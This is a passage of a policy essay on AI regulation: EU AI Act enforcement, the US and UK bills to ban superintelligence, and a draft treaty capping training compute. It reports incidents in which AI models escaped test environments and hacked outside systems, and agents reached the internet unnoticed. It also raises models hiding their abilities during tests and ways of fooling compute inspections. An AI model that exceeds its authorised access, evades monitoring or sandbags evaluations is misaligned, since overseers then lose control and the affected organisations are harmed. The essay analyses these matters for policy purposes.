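The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model recalled from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

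Most companies are expected to show compliance through a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code covers transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and safety and security for the most advanced (The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*). Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in particular: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signing can reduce a later fine. A company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance another way and can expect more requests for information. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign (PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*).

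The Act's first serious test came from incidents inside the labs. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, through a flaw its makers didn't know about (Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, partly by guessing login details it treated as within the scope of the exercise (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post.

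On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than thirty companies received one (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), about one for each company.

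On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their incidents insufficient and asked for more on security, outside evaluation and monitoring (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)). It was still assessing the replies in early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open that month, though Faisal reports that the decision may slip into January.

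California suspended Cruise's robotaxi permits three weeks after a crash. Five months after the Hugging Face incident, the AI Office had not opened a case, although it had no power to do so for the first weeks. This is partly because Cruise needed a permit and the labs don't, so the AI Office has to build a case before it can stop anything. A recall would also work only for models that a company runs on its own computers, because nobody can recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

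It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, a question Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, so a company could argue that a model under test was not yet covered. The Commission could reasonably reply that, under its guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its main training run and developers must manage systemic risks throughout. The guidelines also count a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a service it sells. But they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. OpenAI could add that its incident happened before the Commission had the power to fine.

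### Whether to regulate uses or models

Wang and colleagues think lawmakers should generally target what people do with AI and the consequences, not the model. They base this on four differences between narrow and general AI.

Narrow systems have more in common than the various uses of a general model do. Software that scores job applicants, borrowers or tenants raises much the same worries about fairness and explanation, so one set of rules can cover all of it. A general model can also write children's stories, draft contracts and produce code, where the problems are unsuitable content, invented citations and security holes. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size, so rules for the model end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

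General models are also harder to evaluate than narrow ones because evaluators don't know how they will be used. They raise legal questions that narrow models mostly didn't, including copyright in their output, defamation, fraud with cloned voices, and weapons. Each of these areas has its own laws and experts, and a single AI law may leave those experts out.

The last difference is that more companies are involved in turning general AI into a product. A company that builds a narrow hiring tool usually knows its customers and what they will do with it. The developer of a general model can't foresee most of its uses, and courts are reluctant to hold anyone liable for harm they couldn't foresee, much as they don't hold telephone makers liable for crimes planned by phone. Fine-tuning makes liability even harder to assign because it changes the model. If a software company fine-tunes a general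 model into a hiring tool and the tool discriminates, a court may be unable to separate what the original developer did from what the software company did.

Wang and colleagues also warn that companies redesign products to get around technical definitions. When the EU restricted crops altered by one method of genetic engineering, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer. AI companies could similarly distill a large model into a small one to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP.

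The Commission's guidelines answer some of these objections. Wang and colleagues worry that compute thresholds could catch harmless projects such as climate models, but the output requirement excludes those. The point about many hands can also support duties on the model's developer. The software company in the hiring example can't comply with its own duties without knowing how the model was built, and only the developer has that information. Wang and colleagues themselves say developers should bear some responsibility.

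Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to restrictions on general AI for a different reason. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, leaving time to adapt. They would rather help society absorb failures and recover from them than limit who may build or obtain powerful models. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that they concentrate the technology in a few companies whose failures would then affect everyone.

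Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of a phishing email, which tricks someone into giving away a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or for fraud, so they would put the defences in email filters and web browsers, where the attack arrives. This argument works well for harms that many people can commit on a small scale and that existing defences can catch. It applies less to an attack that only has to succeed once. Narayanan and Kapoor also support measures such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, so they would accept much of what the EU requires for general-purpose models. They disagree with Aguirre about caps and prohibitions.

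Governments have recently moved towards regulating uses, at least in the agreements they sign. On 2 September 2026, G20 ministers meeting in North Carolina adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which the United States had proposed. The principles call for using "existing sector-specific regulatory approaches" where appropriate (MeriTalk) and avoiding new bodies to govern AI (The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026)). They also favour rules on demonstrated harms over rules on hypothetical ones (TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026)).

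All G20 members agreed to the principles, including European ones that already had a new AI regulator in Brussels. The principles aren't binding, so agreeing committed them to nothing, and the vote doesn't show a change of mind. Sector rules also tend to miss general chatbots, as the FDA's do.

### Risks that arise before any use

The main reply to all three positions is that some harm happens before anyone puts a model to use. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, there was no customer, product or declared purpose for a sector regulator to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on AI spreading slowly through the economy, but that gave no protection in this case because the models were still in testing. Stealing or publishing a model's weights also creates a risk before any particular use, and nobody can undo either one.

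Some of the people who build these models have asked for more than rules on uses. Soares reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a "pause" so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. Leading companies have commercial reasons to want everyone to slow down, so this is weak evidence about the size of the risk, though better evidence that they don't expect to slow down individually.

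Wang and colleagues allow for this reply by accepting rules based on a model's technical properties if rules on uses are impractical, if the risk is severe, plausible and caused by the technology itself, and if the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. They give weapons and loss of control as examples of catastrophic risks for which acting afterwards may be too late.

The lab incidents seem to meet the first condition. Laws against hacking already apply, but they work after the fact and usually depend on a person's intent. The second condition is more debatable, since the known damage was limited and a model that guesses a password during a hacking test is partly doing what its testers asked. Whether the third is met depends on the rule. A duty to isolate models during dangerous tests would address these incidents directly and impose little burden. A cap on training would be far more burdensome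 and hard to justify by these incidents alone.

The incidents also count against relying on the EU's present duties. When the Hugging Face break-in happened, developers of the most advanced models had been legally required to assess and reduce systemic risks for almost a year. The lack of fines in that year may partly explain why the duties did not prevent it, and the AI Office's first cases should show whether the threat of fines changes how companies test their models. But even with fines, the Act lets a company train a model without getting permission first. People who think training itself is the most dangerous step want a law that allows regulators to refuse that permission.

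## The American and British bills to ban superintelligence

Two bills introduced in September 2026 would make it a crime to develop superintelligence, which goes further than letting regulators refuse permission to train a model. Both bills set out which systems are banned mainly by what those systems can do. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, links both bills to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control.

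Casar told reporters that his bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about "medical breakthroughs". Neither the American sponsors' summary nor the British draft contains an exemption for narrow systems, so whether the bans would cover them depends on the bills' wording.

### What the American bill would prohibit

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 3 September) gives the sponsors' reasons for the bill. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if their models outpaced their safeguards, and the sponsors said that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. They also cited an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found their own way onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of messages, and which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

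The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The bill also covers systems that fall well short of this. It would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the bill's test for these, which is whether a characteristic "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. Schlangen's article and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe five of them:

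- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development;
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers;
- giving "uplift", meaning significant help, to someone designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving people;
- modifying its own functions.

The sixth may be resistance to shutdown, since the sponsors' announcement named "subverting shutdown commands" as a dangerous ability the ban should cover.

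A separate part of the bill would pause the development of "advanced AI", which it defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The EU uses the same threshold to decide which models' developers have extra duties. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the pause would stop work even on a new model that needed half as much compute.

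The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The company would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

Ending the pause could take years. The EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff two years after the AI Act became law, and an American department would need money from Congress and a president willing to fill its posts. A president who supported the pause could prolong it by leaving a few posts empty, while one who opposed it would have a reason to staff the department quickly and write weak rules.

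Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that violations of the bill could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases. Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

### How the bill changed in three weeks

The bill that the sponsors introduced differs in several ways from the summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September.

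| | Summary of 3 September | Bill of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks | Exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks |
| Danger to humanity | Could disempower humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Dangerous abilities | An agency monitors models for them and supervises their removal | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays one |
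| Pause | Covers "advanced AI", with no number | Covers systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more |
| After the pause | Model review | Company charter, plan before development, approval before release |

Under the summary, a system that matched people at a broad range of tasks would have been superintelligence, so the permanent ban would have covered what Aguirre calls full AGI. The introduced bill drops the word "match", so a system that only equals people falls outside its main definition. The precursor list probably still covers such a system, because a system that can do everything an AI researcher does can automate AI research.

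The definition also leaves open which humans a system has to beat, and at which tasks. Leading models already match experts on many standardised tests, so some might qualify if an evaluator compared them with an average adult on written tests. They would be much less likely to qualify if the evaluator compared them with leading professionals doing a year's work.

The word "superintelligence" has also become less clear. President Trump said in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call. In that usage, a ban on superintelligence would cover all AI.

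### The British draft and its origins

ControlAI, a campaign group, wrote the British bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the bill as a first step towards an international agreement. The group published its draft before the bill reached Parliament, so the version Sobel introduced may differ in places.

Many of the ideas come from *A Narrow Path*, a plan that ControlAI published in 2024. Its first phase was meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It called for bans on AI that improves other AI, on AI that can break out of its environment, and on "unbounded" AI, whose developers cannot justify in advance what it will and won't be able to do. It also proposed a licensing system to keep general AI below a set level. The draft bill keeps the ban on AI that improves AI but has no licences and no rule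 against unbounded systems. The absence of that rule is a loss for narrow AI, because the developer of a mammogram reader could show the limits of its product far more easily than a chatbot developer could.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as a system that could do serious harm to national security because it is able to overpower, bypass or "render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not mention the system's intelligence.

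This definition does not compare the AI with humans or require it to be general. A specialised hacking program that could shut down police and military communications across the country might therefore count as superintelligence, even if it could do nothing else. An AI that outperformed every scientist alive would not count if it had no way to defeat the authorities, though it is hard to imagine such a system lacking one. The test is close to what people fear, but it will surprise anyone who expects the bill to cover only general AI.

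The draft handles precursors in three groups:

- Resources, which must include computing power, are subject to monitoring. The Home Secretary can designate large suppliers, who must record who uses their chips, how much they use and, where known, what for. Any supplier who suspects that a customer is breaking the law must report it.
- Skills are subject to restraint. The government must specify four: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. Developers must take prescribed precautions to avoid "material improvements" in them, such as filtering training data and not rewarding the behaviour.
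- "Accelerants" are subject to prohibition. The only one the draft names is automated AI research.

A skill counts only if a system can exercise it "independently", without meaningful human direction of the important steps. Ministers can add skills, but Parliament must approve each addition.

### Offences and powers in the British draft

The draft would make it an offence to develop superintelligence intentionally, or to act with reckless disregard for the risk of developing it. Helping someone else do so would also be an offence, and the draft counts a deliberate attempt to improve one of the four skills as help. People accused of intentional development could not defend themselves by arguing that the work was meant to bring benefits, followed a voluntary safety code or was a side effect of other research.

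Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would have to order the model's weights destroyed unless investigators needed them as evidence. Conducting automated AI research would carry the same penalties as developing superintelligence. The Home Secretary would later set the fine for companies that failed to take the prescribed precautions.

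Inspectors could enter business premises, demand access to a model and test it themselves. They could forbid the company to watch or record the tests, which would stop a developer from training its next model to pass them. If a precursor skill approached a dangerous level, the Home Secretary could order the company to stop an activity for up to six months, even if nobody had broken a rule, and could renew the order. British officials could then stop a lab as quickly as California stopped Cruise, even though the lab has no permit to suspend.

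The law would apply if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in Britain. It might therefore apply to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, even if the company trained a model in an American data centre.

### A protein model, a coding agent and a customer-service bot

Most of the American bill's tests clearly would not restrict AlphaFold. It doesn't beat people in most domains, and by Aguirre's figures its training took a fifty-thousandth of the compute that would trigger the pause. Neither bill's tests depend on whether a model is general, so the dispute over how to classify AlphaFold 3 would not matter.

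The weapons characteristic is more of a problem. A better structure predictor helps anyone who designs proteins, including someone designing a toxin, and a single precursor is enough for a ban whatever the model's size. The developer could reply that predicting how a protein folds could never "lead to" superintelligence, but the sponsors put weapons uplift on the list, which suggests they think it qualifies automatically. The bill therefore only partly protects Casar's medical breakthroughs. Small medical models fall outside the pause, but a powerful biological model might still be banned, and researchers who rely on the newest general models would have to wait for the new department. The British draft is more lenient here, because a model that gives a structure to a scientist, who then decides what to make, doesn't design weapons independently.

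A current coding agent would fare worse under the American bill. It probably doesn't meet the bill's main definition, although its underlying general model can do much more than write code. But AI developers use such agents in their own research, and the bill's sponsors said in a press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that account the agent has a banned characteristic, and even a firm that uses it only to write payroll software would be breaking the law by possessing it.

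In Britain the firm could keep its agent, because the draft prohibits automating AI research but not possessing a tool that could do it. An AI lab that used the same agent to design and run its own training experiments would commit a crime. Improving the agent could also be difficult. The precautions must address abilities that are likely to carry over into a precursor skill, and a model that gets better at finding bugs will usually get better at finding security holes.

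The last system is a general model that an airline uses only to answer questions about bookings. Medical device law or the EU's high-risk rules would treat this product largely according to its declared purpose. A company can't avoid a capability test by declaring a narrow purpose. If training the model would take 10²⁵ operations or more, the American pause would stop its development whatever its maker planned to sell. The precursor ban is less clear, because the company could argue that its filters keep the bot from ever "displaying" a banned ability. The September summary addressed this, at least for the main definition, by including systems that someone could easily modify. In Britain, the model's developer would have to take the precautions, and the airline would be largely unaffected.

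The narrow alternative would be a booking bot trained from scratch on airline questions. The pause would not apply to it, and almost certainly neither ban would. In this example, the bills work as a two-track law should, and they work better than rules based on intended use.

### Testing for abilities that do not exist yet

Capability tests come late, which matters more when the law prohibits development itself, as both bills do. A developer can estimate a model's compute before training starts, but it cannot reliably predict whether the finished model will be able to hack into a bank. By the time a test shows that it can, the developer has already done what the law forbids.

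One partial answer is to test a model repeatedly during training and stop when it gets close to a limit. The developer would still need legal protection for reporting what it found, because otherwise the safest course would be not to test. The British draft provides some protection by requiring the government to set up a self-reporting scheme for accidental results, open to developers who had taken the prescribed measures. If a model improved at a precursor skill, a court would presume there had been a substantial risk, but the prosecution would still have to prove that the developer had behaved unreasonably.

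Even the test results can be hard to interpret. If inspectors built 20 mock company networks, and a model broke into six of them and its successor into nine, the difference could easily be luck. Luck would be a very unlikely explanation if the numbers were 60 and 90 out of 200, but building and running 200 realistic networks takes much more work. Under the British draft, someone with relevant expertise decides whether an improvement is "meaningful", and experts could disagree about whether a rise from six to nine out of 20 qualifies.

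Nobody can directly test whether a system could disempower humanity or defeat the British army. Evaluators would have to infer the answer from tests of narrower abilities, such as hacking and persuasion, and no one knows what combination of scores would indicate a threat of that kind. A system that capable might also hide its abilities during the tests.

The phrase "could lead to" raises a different problem because it has no natural limit. Better memory, better planning, or an ability to learn from fewer examples could each lead to superintelligence. A court might restrict the phrase to things that resemble the six listed characteristics, but a developer who risked prison would not want to rely on that.

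Some of the listed characteristics are also broad, at least as Roll Call describes them. A poker program deceives people when it bluffs, and a spam filter that retrains itself on each day's mail modifies its own functions. Both are narrow systems. A prosecutor is unlikely to bring a case over either, but their protection would depend on the prosecutor's judgment rather than on the law.

The United States has banned products by listing their features before. The 1994 federal assault weapons ban covered rifles that took a detachable magazine and had at least two listed features, such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount, which an inspector could identify by looking at the gun. Manufacturers removed the features and went on selling similar rifles.

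### Objections and the sponsors' answers

Schlangen mainly argues that the American bill would outlaw the AI that leading labs develop today. He cites the sponsors' own statements that current models can automate research and hack into computers, both of which are on the bill's list of banned characteristics. He accepts that people could argue about whether AI is "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

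This reading of the text seems right, and it conflicts with the assurance in If Anyone Builds It that a ban need not take away today's chatbots. If the leading general models have even one of the six characteristics, this bill would take them away, and "possess" could cover anyone who had downloaded a capable open model. Casar's statement that the bill would not pause all AI is true, but it doesn't address this criticism. The sponsors could fix the problem by exempting models released before a certain date, or by specifying how much of the research process a system must be able to do unaided.

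Sanders might reply that today's models are dangerous enough to justify this. He told reporters that if the industry's leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products even more advanced. That is a good argument for pausing new models, but a weaker one for criminalizing possession of models that millions of people already use.

Schlangen also objects to punishing recklessness. Criminal law often does this, for example when a dangerous driver kills a pedestrian, but drivers know roughly what dangerous driving is. Recklessness about whether a characteristic "could lead to" superintelligence is much harder to recognise. The British draft is fairer on this point because the government would have to publish the required precautions and explain which threat each one addresses.

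The American bill's pause would also delay the benefits of better general models, even for harmless uses, until the department was ready. The British draft has no such pause, but its restraints on skills could have a similar effect on coding and cybersecurity. Companies use models to find flaws in their own software before criminals do, and a rule against improving a model's ability to break into systems would also hold back this defensive work.

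Some people in the technology industry and elsewhere told Casar that the United States should not impose a pause without an international agreement. His bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on such an agreement. He rejects letting companies set their own limits, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry". President Trump takes the opposite view and describes AI as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

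Some employees of AI labs support the bill. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Support from individual employees shows that some well-informed people are worried, but not how many.

In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Supporters argue for the bill on grounds of sovereignty as much as safety. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes one supporter who described superintelligence in a speech as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command".

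### Where the bills stand

Neither bill is close to becoming law. The American bill is unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans control, and it will lapse when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The British bill comes from a backbench MP, and such bills rarely pass without the government's support.

An older, milder American bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed it. According to CongressDocket's summary, the bill defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition for Congress to approve. The bill also defines superintelligence, partly by long-term autonomous operation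 and superhuman cognitive performance, but a developer would need only the compute figure to know whether its system counted as advanced.

The fine for breaking the rules would be at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025 and will lapse in January too.

A compute threshold protects narrow AI better than a list of abilities does, because narrow systems tend to be small. AlphaFold is about 500,000 times below the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold, and its developer could prove that with a calculation. But any fixed threshold goes out of date. By the estimates in *The Closing Window*, the tenfold gap between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ corresponds to between seven months and two years of progress. A model below the lower threshold could, by the end of 2028, be as capable as one that the higher threshold covers today.

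### Banning only recursive self-improvement

In November 2026 Casar suggested a narrower ban, posting "Ban RSI". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. The day before his post, the evaluation group METR had estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on RSI would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican votes. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also treats automated AI research as urgent, but its *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a committee of both chambers to take up the problem.

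When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to his existing bill. But Schlangen points out that the bill uses the term only once and never defines it. The British draft has a definition that American legislators could borrow. It covers AI that chooses research questions, designs or trains other AI, generates training data, sets up reward systems, runs whole research projects or designs AI chips. Such work counts only if the AI has "material autonomy", meaning that it shapes the goals or methods without a person having specified or approved them before each important stage.

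A ban like this would not affect most products, including coding agents that people use for ordinary software. It would also be easier to enforce than a ban on abilities, since few companies train leading models and their records would show who approved each experiment. It would apply to some narrow AI, such as a program that lays out AI chips on its own, but not to a general chatbot that helps a researcher think through an idea.

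It is difficult to decide what counts as approval. If AI agents propose 200 experiments a day and an engineer spends two minutes on each, she will spend six hours and forty minutes a day approving them. She will have met the terms of the British definition, but the agents will still have chosen the direction of the research.

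## A draft treaty that limits computing power

A law against automated AI research binds only the labs in the country that passes it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty meant to cover every country. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, published it in November 2025. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while people kept using the AI they already have.

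The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far above human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It treats any unauthorised training above its compute limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to test whether a model meets the definition. The draft limits compute as a second choice to limiting capabilities directly, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

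### The limits on training

| Limit | What it applies to | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Any training run | Report it and get approval first |
| 10²³ FLOP | Further training of a model that existed before the treaty | Prohibited |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Any training run | Prohibited |
| 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent | Chips in one place or networked together | Only in monitored sites |

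The 10²⁴ FLOP cap is a thousandth of Aguirre's and a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Leading models already exceeded it when the authors chose it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The authors estimate that 50 to 100 existing models were over the cap by then. The treaty would let people keep using these models, since anyone can download many of them, but would stop developers from improving them much.

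The caps apply to each run, and the draft has no rule for adding up several runs on one model. A developer could therefore ask for ten further runs, each just under 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors could refuse, because every run above 10²² FLOP needs their approval, but a rule limiting the total would be safer.

### What narrow systems could do

Training most narrow AI takes far too little compute for the treaty to affect it. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold used about a fiftieth of the compute that would require approval. The company that fine-tuned an open model to rank job applicants used even less.

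The treaty would restrict large narrow models more. The European Commission's example of a narrow weather model, trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, is exactly at the treaty's cap, and a model trained with slightly more would need an exemption. The treaty's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, could grant exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and anything else its director considers safe. An exempt project could exceed the cap under supervision, and below the cap it could expect approval by default.

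The United States and China could each veto an exemption, and either might veto one for a foreign carmaker to protect its own carmakers.

### The limits on research

Researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute, so a cap on compute alone would not be enough. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose training much more effective, allow training across scattered sites, or improve AI chips or their manufacture. The inspectorate would sort this research into "controlled" work, which it monitors, and "banned" work, which nobody may fund, teach or publish.

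Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling, would stay unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities. That condition is hard to apply in advance. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of work on machine translation, which an inspector might well have classed as an application. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2.

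The chip restrictions would also limit narrow AI. Hospitals, weather services and carmakers use the same kinds of chips as the AI labs, so they would have to do without faster chips too.

### Finding the chips and moving them

To enforce the treaty, governments would first have to locate the hardware. They would order owners to report every cluster above the 16-chip threshold, then compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records. One H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so large sites need power lines and cooling that satellites can detect. The authors think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

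The table gives their estimates of how fast clusters of different sizes could train a model, and when authorities should have registered them.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

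This timetable conflicts with the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to find and move every cluster above the threshold. Smuggled chips are another problem. The paper estimates that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably already reached China this way. Anyone who kept 1,000 of them hidden could train a model at ten times the cap in about four months.

Large data centres could stay where they are, with inspectors on site. Owners of clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would have to move them into shared facilities and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Moving chips later would require 14 days' notice and the inspectorate's approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

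New chips should be easier to track. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier draft, Scher (2025) guesses that about three factories in the world make the main component of AI chips. Inspectors could track everything that leaves those factories.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to give inspectors access to all its code and data, and an estimate of the compute the run would use. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present and approve the run in writing. They would also check that the code used only methods on an approved list. During training, the inspectorate could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying.

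Inspectors also have to check sites that claim only to run existing models. Large-scale training splits the data among groups of chips, which must keep exchanging their adjustments to the model's weights. Running a finished model requires much less communication between groups. Limiting these sites to slow cables between groups would therefore make large-scale training very inefficient while barely affecting ordinary use. Scher warns that this limit might stop working if developers get better at training over slow connections, which is one reason the treaty restricts research on such training.

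Inspectors can also check an operator's record of what its chips did by repeating a random sample of the work elsewhere and comparing the results. If the operator has falsified a tenth of a long record, each random check has a 90% chance of missing the fraud. All of the checks would miss it about 12% of the time with 20 checks (0.9²⁰), and about 1% of the time with 44. Inspectors can catch large frauds by repeating a small part of the work, but only on chips they know about.

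If inspectors could not verify a site by any method, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

### Controls built into the chips

Aguirre would have the chips do much of this work. Keep The Future Human lists five controls, which rely on a secret cryptographic key that each chip holds and uses to sign messages:

- Metered use gives a chip permission for a set amount of computing. It stops when that runs out, and the authority can shut a model down by not renewing the permission. Several governments could share this power, for example by requiring signatures from any three out of five.
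- Attested training produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute that went into a model.
- Geolocation times a chip's reply to a signed message. A reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most about 150 km away, because the signal cannot travel there and back faster than light.
- Approved connections let a chip exchange data only with the chips on a list, which limits the size of a cluster.
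- A speed limit caps how fast a model can run.

Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of these controls, which he compares to the feature that locks a stolen phone. Scher is more cautious because the chips' owner may be a government whose engineers can take them apart. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that chips able to resist secret tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though they hope engineers could adapt existing chips in one or two years. Both views could be right, because early controls might stop a company from cheating long before they could stop a country.

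### Telling a weather model from a language model

Suppose a weather service and an AI lab rent identical chips. The weather service has permission to train a forecasting model, and the lab secretly wants to train a language model. Measurements of power, heat and network traffic probably could not distinguish the two training runs, because both models learn by the same cycle of multiplying numbers and adjusting weights, and they may share a design. The slow-cable method separates training from ordinary use, but it doesn't reveal what a model is being trained to do.

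An inspector who could read the code and data could easily tell a weather model from a language model, because weather models train on grids of temperature, pressure and wind, while language models train on text. A lab could still show inspectors weather data and then train on something else. Rerunning the training would help to catch this, as would attested training if the chips were secure. Inspectors could also test the finished model, since a weather model cannot write an essay. But Scher describes research on verifying workloads as early-stage, so these checks are plausible but unproven.

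Older forecasting programs, which solve physics equations, would be easier to identify. They usually need more precise numbers than AI does, and the draft would let inspectors restrict a chip's precision. The supercomputers that run them would still count as covered clusters and need monitoring.

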